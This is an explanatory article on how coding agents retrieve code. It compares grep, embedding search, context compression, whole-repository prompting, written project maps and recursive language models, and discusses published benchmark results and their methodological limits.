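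Other companies keep grep and add semantic search. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about a codebase with both tools than with grep alone. The benefits in daily use look smaller. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, describes a test on Cursor's users in which semantic search led to a 2.6% increase in the share of generated code that stayed in large projects. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search shortened tasks by 2% without changing the quality of the results. Most of these companies' agents use strong models, which can often find the right code with grep after a few more attempts.

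Small models benefit more from semantic search. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters either grep alone or grep plus colgrep, a semantic search tool that one of the researchers created. Before special training, the model found 26.1% of the needed files in SWE-bench Lite with grep alone and 56.5% with both tools. After training with each setup, the figures were 70.6% and 72.7%, so most of the advantage disappeared once the model learned what to search for. When the trained model had to name the exact functions, its F1 was 25.1 with grep alone and 9.5 with both tools. The training rewarded only the choice of files, so it didn't directly teach either version to name functions.

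### Compressing the retrieved code

A harness can compress the code it has retrieved instead of leaving out whole files. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) compares three ways to do this. The first deletes individual tokens that a small model can easily predict. The second converts the code into a short series of vectors, which the model receives in place of ordinary tokens. The third turns the code into an image for a model that can process images.

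The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models on Python code, with the context compressed to about a quarter of its length. The scores are BLEU, a measure of text overlap that Meta also used for Code Llama.

| Model and context | Completing code | Writing a whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no context | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, full context | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tokens deleted | 29.7–30.3 | 6.9–7.5 |
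| Qwen2.5-Coder, vectors | 37.2–41.3 | 12.2–13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no context | 20.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, full context | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image | 24.1 | 4.5 |

Deleting tokens removed nearly all the benefit of the retrieved code. This method tends to delete imports and indentation because they are easy to predict, but imports connect files and Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop or function. A 3-billion-parameter model completed code worse with the pruned code than with no context. Images worked almost as well as full text for completing code but hardly helped with whole functions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of detail about how files fit together.

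Vectors appear to work better than the original code, and the researchers conclude that the vectors filter out irrelevant material. But the module that creates them had been trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, and the model given full context had not. The gains may come largely from this training. Scores also stayed almost level as compression rose from 4 to 128 times. At 128 times, 12,800 tokens of code become about 100 vectors, which seem unlikely to preserve every function name and constant. On Java, the vectors improved BLEU little or not at all over full context.

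Text overlap is also a poor measure of whether code is reliable. If a model writes `tax_rate / 10` instead of `tax_rate / 100`, the BLEU score barely changes, but every invoice is wrong. A fairer test would be to train the full-context model on the same examples, then run the functions that both versions write.

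## Whether larger windows will replace retrieval

Giving a model the whole project avoids the risk that a search will miss a file such as `regions.py`, so programmers have argued since the first million-token windows about whether retrieval will still be needed. Tests so far suggest that larger windows make some kinds of retrieval unnecessary, especially on small projects, but that something will still have to choose what enters the window. Agents increasingly make that choice themselves.

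### Three predictions about retrieval

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as retrieval, which people in this debate usually call RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation. Some use the term for any method that brings outside text into the window, while others mean only embedding search over a database prepared in advance. An agent that runs grep does retrieval only in the broader sense.

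If retrieval is only a workaround for small windows, it should fade as windows grow. *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), a blog post by the developer AkitaOnRails, argues that long windows and grep have ended the need for a database of embeddings in every project. According to the post, early models took 4,000 tokens, or 32,000 at best, so developers had to cut documents into pieces and hope that the search returned the right ones.

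Other practitioners expect selecting context to remain necessary because irrelevant text does harm. Sadogursky and Debois (2026), in *The Right 300 Tokens Beat 100k Noisy Ones*, blame bloated windows and stuffed prompts for the failures of coding agents. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AOCI*, argue that even with a million-token window, most of a large codebase is irrelevant to its core logic and scatters the model's attention.

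A third view is that agents will continue to select which code to read, but their own searches will replace prebuilt indexes. Nik Pash of Cline, which makes a coding agent, takes this position in jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025). Pash previously built a popular open-source tool for embedding search, but now thinks code is structured enough for an agent to explore directly.

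### After "RAG is dead"

Breunig places the height of the "RAG is dead" period at the end of 2024. People hoped that a large enough window would remove the need to select what goes into the context or to build agents. By October 2026, Breunig's account of the field was mostly about how long contexts fail. A false statement can enter the context and keep influencing the model, as when Gemini searched for tea in Pokémon. The model can rely on a long history instead of what it learned in training. Irrelevant facts can affect an answer, and instructions or tool results can contradict one another.

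Breunig expects this work to stay hard however good models become, because even people who know each other well struggle to give clear instructions. This argument is stronger for instructions than for code, because a programmer may never have written down what an invoice should look like, but the files do show how `total_price` works. Breunig is also editing a handbook on the subject and cofounded a startup in the field, so has an interest in its survival.

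### Giving the model the whole repository

In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues tested whether a long context window could replace an agent's search tools. They gave Gemini models a bug report from SWE-bench Verified and the project's code, but no way to open files or run commands. In a single reply, the model had to restate the relevant code, reason step by step and write the fix as find-and-replace edits.

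The prompt often left out part of the project. Only 21.2% of the 500 problems had a repository that fitted in Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window. Removing comments, documentation, tests and files in other languages raised the share to 85.0%. For the rest, the model ranked the files using only the folder structure and the bug report, and software added them in that order until the window was full. The prompt included the files that needed changing for 98.8% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's window was half as large, so that model probably received an incomplete project more often.

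The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this method and by two others that used the same models. Agentless follows fixed stages that include embedding search, and CodeAct, the OpenHands agent, runs its own searches.

| Model | Repository in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |

The comparison uses the same models and problems, but the budgets differ. Jiang and colleagues report average costs per problem of $2.60 for their method, $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Their method and Agentless also generated eight patches per problem and used tests and a majority vote to choose one. Results also depended on how well the harness fit the model. Agentless solved only 11.0% of the problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro until the researchers adapted it, and they made no similar changes to CodeAct.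 With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CodeAct solved 58.0%, more than any version of whole-repository prompting.

A variant of the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the extra code. Gemini 1.5 Pro first read the repository to choose six files, then wrote the patch from those files alone. It solved 39.2% of the tasks this way, against 38.0% with everything in the prompt, so the rest of the repository made little difference when it wrote the patch.

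In this experiment, a large context window worked well for choosing files. When each method could select six files, the long-context model made 75 selection errors over the whole benchmark, compared with 119 for Agentless's embedding search and 88 for its combination of embeddings and prompting.

The closest later test, by Raju and colleagues, had a much worse result. GPT-5-nano solved nothing from 64,000-token prompts. But Jiang and colleagues used larger models, allowed eight attempts, and avoided the diff format that spoiled many of GPT-5-nano's patches, so GPT-5-nano's failure doesn't show that whole-repository prompting can't work. The models in both studies are too old to show how well it would work today.

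### Which arguments would survive a perfect model

If a future model could read a million tokens for almost nothing and use all of them perfectly, only some of the reasons to select which code to give it would disappear.

The cost argument for retrieval would disappear, though it still matters today. In Sam-Bodden's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 94,000 tokens of context per solved issue with whole files and 19,000 with trimmed ones, although the trimmed files also showed where to make the edit. Caching already narrows such gaps. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut their cost per problem from $2.60 to about $0.73, slightly less than CodeAct's, if programmers kept asking about the same version of a project.

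Length degradation would also disappear, by assumption, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect recall at a million tokens is progress toward that. However, extra text can still cause harm no matter how well a model reads it. If a project's notes give two rules for storing tax rates and don't show which is current, a model that reads perfectly still has to guess until someone removes the old rule or labels it as outdated.

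Size would remain a problem for any finite window. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit in two million tokens. The figure in their own tests was 21.2%, but those tests used SWE-bench, which draws on popular, long-lived projects, while most GitHub repositories are small. Commercial codebases can be larger still, and a programmer may also need to include server logs, old bug reports and the source code of libraries.

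Even a perfect model would have trouble with files that change. If a colleague edits `regions.py` after the harness has loaded it, the model will use the old tax rates unless the harness detects the edit and loads the new version. An index can also go out of date. According to Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026), Cursor handles this with a Merkle tree, in which every file has a fingerprint computed from its contents and every folder has one computed from the fingerprints inside it. If a folder's fingerprint is unchanged, Cursor can skip everything in it, so it reprocesses only the files that changed.

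Access permissions would matter however good the model was. If a contractor isn't allowed to read a company's payroll code, that code has to stay out of the model's context window when the contractor uses it, because the model could repeat the code in an answer. Cursor lets new team members reuse a colleague's index to save time, and Plushcap reports that Cursor checks cryptographic hashes so that each person can search only authorised code.

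Size, changing files and permissions are therefore lasting reasons to control what enters the window, but none of them requires embeddings. A harness could address all three by letting an agent open current files, one at a time, from the folders that the programmer is allowed to read.

### Why Claude Code dropped its index

Claude Code works in roughly this way. Boris Cherny, its creator at Anthropic, wrote that early versions used RAG with a local database of embeddings, but that "agentic search generally works better". He added that it was simpler and avoided problems with security, privacy, staleness and reliability. *Agentic search* on Vadim's blog quotes this statement and also cites another Claude engineer, who was surprised that agentic search had won "by a lot" in testing.

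Cherny's concerns about an index, staleness and privacy, are close to the arguments from changing files and permissions. An index is a second copy of information about the code, which somebody has to update and protect. The performance claim is harder to judge because the statements include no scores, tasks or costs.

Anthropic also earns money from the tokens that repeated searches use. In *Why I'm Against Claude Code's Grep-Only Retrieval?*, Zilliz complains that the approach "burns too many tokens", but Zilliz sells a database for embeddings, so it benefits if developers use embeddings instead of grep.

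According to Laravel's *Semantic memory or just Markdown?*, Anthropic advises developers to start with agentic search and add semantic retrieval when the scale or variety of the material requires it. In the post's small-scale example, a developer built semantic search for an agent's saved notes and removed it five days later, because a few dozen short files didn't justify an index that could go out of date.

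### Cursor's case for keeping an index

Cursor has published the best-known figures on the other side. It reports that adding semantic search to grep raised accuracy by an average of 12.5%, but the gain varied widely between models. Aigazine's *AI code search gets smarter while crypto mining faces tax pressure* lists gains of 23.5% for Composer, 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5% for GPT-5. Composer is Cursor's own model, and Cursor also trained the embedding model, using records of agents' past sessions. Because Cursor sells the complete product, independent tests would be more convincing.

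The effect on real users was much smaller. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that semantic search increased the share of generated code that users kept by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in large projects. Cursor also found that users sent dissatisfied follow-up requests 2.2% more often without semantic search.

The small averages don't necessarily contradict the larger gains in accuracy. AI Engineer, reporting a talk by an engineer at the search-database company turbopuffer, points out that many requests don't need semantic search. If semantic search affected only one request in ten, for example, an average gain of 2.6% would mean a gain of 26% on those requests. Cursor's results are compatible with Anthropic's advice, since both suggest that an index is most useful in large projects.

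The talk also describes embeddings as saved computing work. An agent with grep has to discover the project again in every session, whereas an index saves part of that work for later sessions to reuse. This advantage grows with the number of sessions, and it would persist even if both methods found the same files. Cursor has also built a text-search engine, Instant Grep, to outperform ordinary tools on large codebases (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

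### Written maps of a project

An index can also describe the code in words. In the system that Liu and colleagues propose, a language model writes a short entry for each file, giving its purpose, related files, interfaces and main design decisions. The whole index is a few hundred lines long, and the model reads it before every task. When a file changes, only its entry needs rewriting.

The researchers compared the map with three coding agents on 19 tasks in five commercial systems. Work done with the map ended with no defects, while the agents introduced defects in 12 of the tasks and used 4 to 130 times as many tokens. Several of the researchers work for the company that built the system and uses it in its own products, so other teams would need to reproduce the result.

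A map can help a model find code, but it is a poor substitute for the code. Sam-Bodden tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave. The model answered 27 correctly from the source code and only four from summaries of up to 180 tokens. The score from summaries was the same whether Sonnet or a model with 3 billion parameters wrote them. For the tax bug, a map entry might show that `regions.py` stores tax rates, but the model would still have to open the file to find that they are percentages.

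Even companies that sell embedding search are moving toward preparing information in advance. In Software Engineering Daily's *Moving Beyond RAG with Precomputed Context* (2026), an executive at the database company Pinecone discusses this approach as a response to problems with running a new search for every question, such as repeated work and inconsistent answers.

### Full context, RAG and agents on the same questions

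*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches, all with GPT-5, on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts, including some code repositories. Oolong-Synthetic requires counting and combining facts from throughout a text, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered across 100,000 web documents. The table gives each method's score out of 100 and its average cost per question.

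| Method | LongBench v2 | Oolong-Synthetic | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | 61.0, $0.43 | 59.2, $1.42 | 20.0, $0.28 |
| One embedding search (RAG) | 50.5, $0.02 | 45.5, $0.05 | 65.0, $0.11 |
| Agent with embedding search | 59.0, $0.06 | 31.4, $0.09 | 72.5, $0.24 |
| Codex with its ordinary tools | 61.5, $0.13 | 71.8, $0.19 | 88.5, $0.70 |

LongBench v2 is the fairest test of full context, since its texts average 188,000 tokens. Putting the whole text in the context window scored 10.5 points higher than a single search but cost about 18 times as much. Codex kept the text in files and read parts of it, which matched the full-context score for less than a third of the price.

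The other two columns are less informative about long windows. Oolong-Synthetic's texts average 536,000 tokens, so the researchers split the longer ones into overlapping pieces and had GPT-5 combine the answers. For BrowseComp-Plus, they filled the window with a random sample of about 100,000 tokens from a collection of 750 million, so a score of 20% is almost no evidence of how well the model reads.

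Adding an index to Codex lowered its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 88.5 to 84.0 with embedding search and to 78.5 with BM25. Codex also ran fewer searches of its own, about eight per question with embedding search and ten with BM25, down from 15 with neither. Cao and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the added tool and missed material the tool didn't rank highly. But in a smaller test on 100 of these questions, embedding search made no real difference (90 against 89), so only the loss with BM25 was consistent.

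These results support agentic search for finding facts in text. They are weaker evidence about programming, because few of the questions involved code and none required the agent to change code. Semantic search did help in Cursor's tests on codebases. Those results may also differ because Cursor's embedding model was trained to search code.

### Keeping the prompt outside the window

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, went further and removed even the user's prompt from the window. Their software stores the prompt as a variable in a running Python session. The model receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to examine the rest. That code can also call a language model on selected pieces. Once it had split the shop project into files, the model might write:

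```python
users = [name for name in files if "total_price" in files[name]]
notes = {name: ask("Which unit does this file use for tax rates?\n" + files[name])
         for name in users}
```

The first line finds every file that mentions `total_price`, and the second uses a separate model call to read each one. The answers stay in the variable `notes`, and only the beginning of anything the main model prints enters its context window. That window can therefore stay nearly empty while the separate calls process millions of tokens.

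Zhang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. They also tested two ordinary coding agents, with the project either in the prompt or in a file. The scores are percentages.

| Model and method | Project in the prompt | Project stored outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, alone and as a recursive model | 24 | 62 |
| GPT-5 in OpenCode | 18 | 64 |
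| Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code | 12 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, alone and as a recursive model | 20 | 56 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B in OpenCode | 12 | 40 |

Every score in the first column is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because some of the prompts exceeded the models' windows. The table therefore shows the effect of prompts overflowing the window, not how well a model would do with a window large enough for the project. It also doesn't test retrieval fairly, because the agent with BM25, which scored 22%, started with the whole project in its prompt.

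Most of the improvement comes from storing the project outside the context window, and recursion adds little for these questions. OpenCode did as well as the recursive method with GPT-5, and a version of the recursive method that couldn't call other models scored 58%. With GPT-5, the recursive method cost an average of $0.11 per question, compared with $0.13 for putting everything in the prompt.

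Recursion helped much more on a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with the list in its window, 43.9 when it could write code to examine the list, and 58.0 when that code could also call a model. A larger window couldn't have helped, because the list already fitted easily. Finding every pair of functions that do the same job would be a similar programming problem. A project with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs, so a program that checks them systematically is likely to be more reliable than a model reading the code once.

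More layers of recursion can make results worse. When the called models could call others, to a depth of three, Qwen3-Coder's score on the repository questions fell from 56% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread through the layers. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and a sharp rise in token use.

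The same idea can apply to an agent's history. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), an agent logs its actions in a file and writes code to search it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the agent came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harnesses while using between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens. This result may not carry over to programming. When Salle and colleagues gave coding agents a file of their full history, the agents did not clearly benefit from it.
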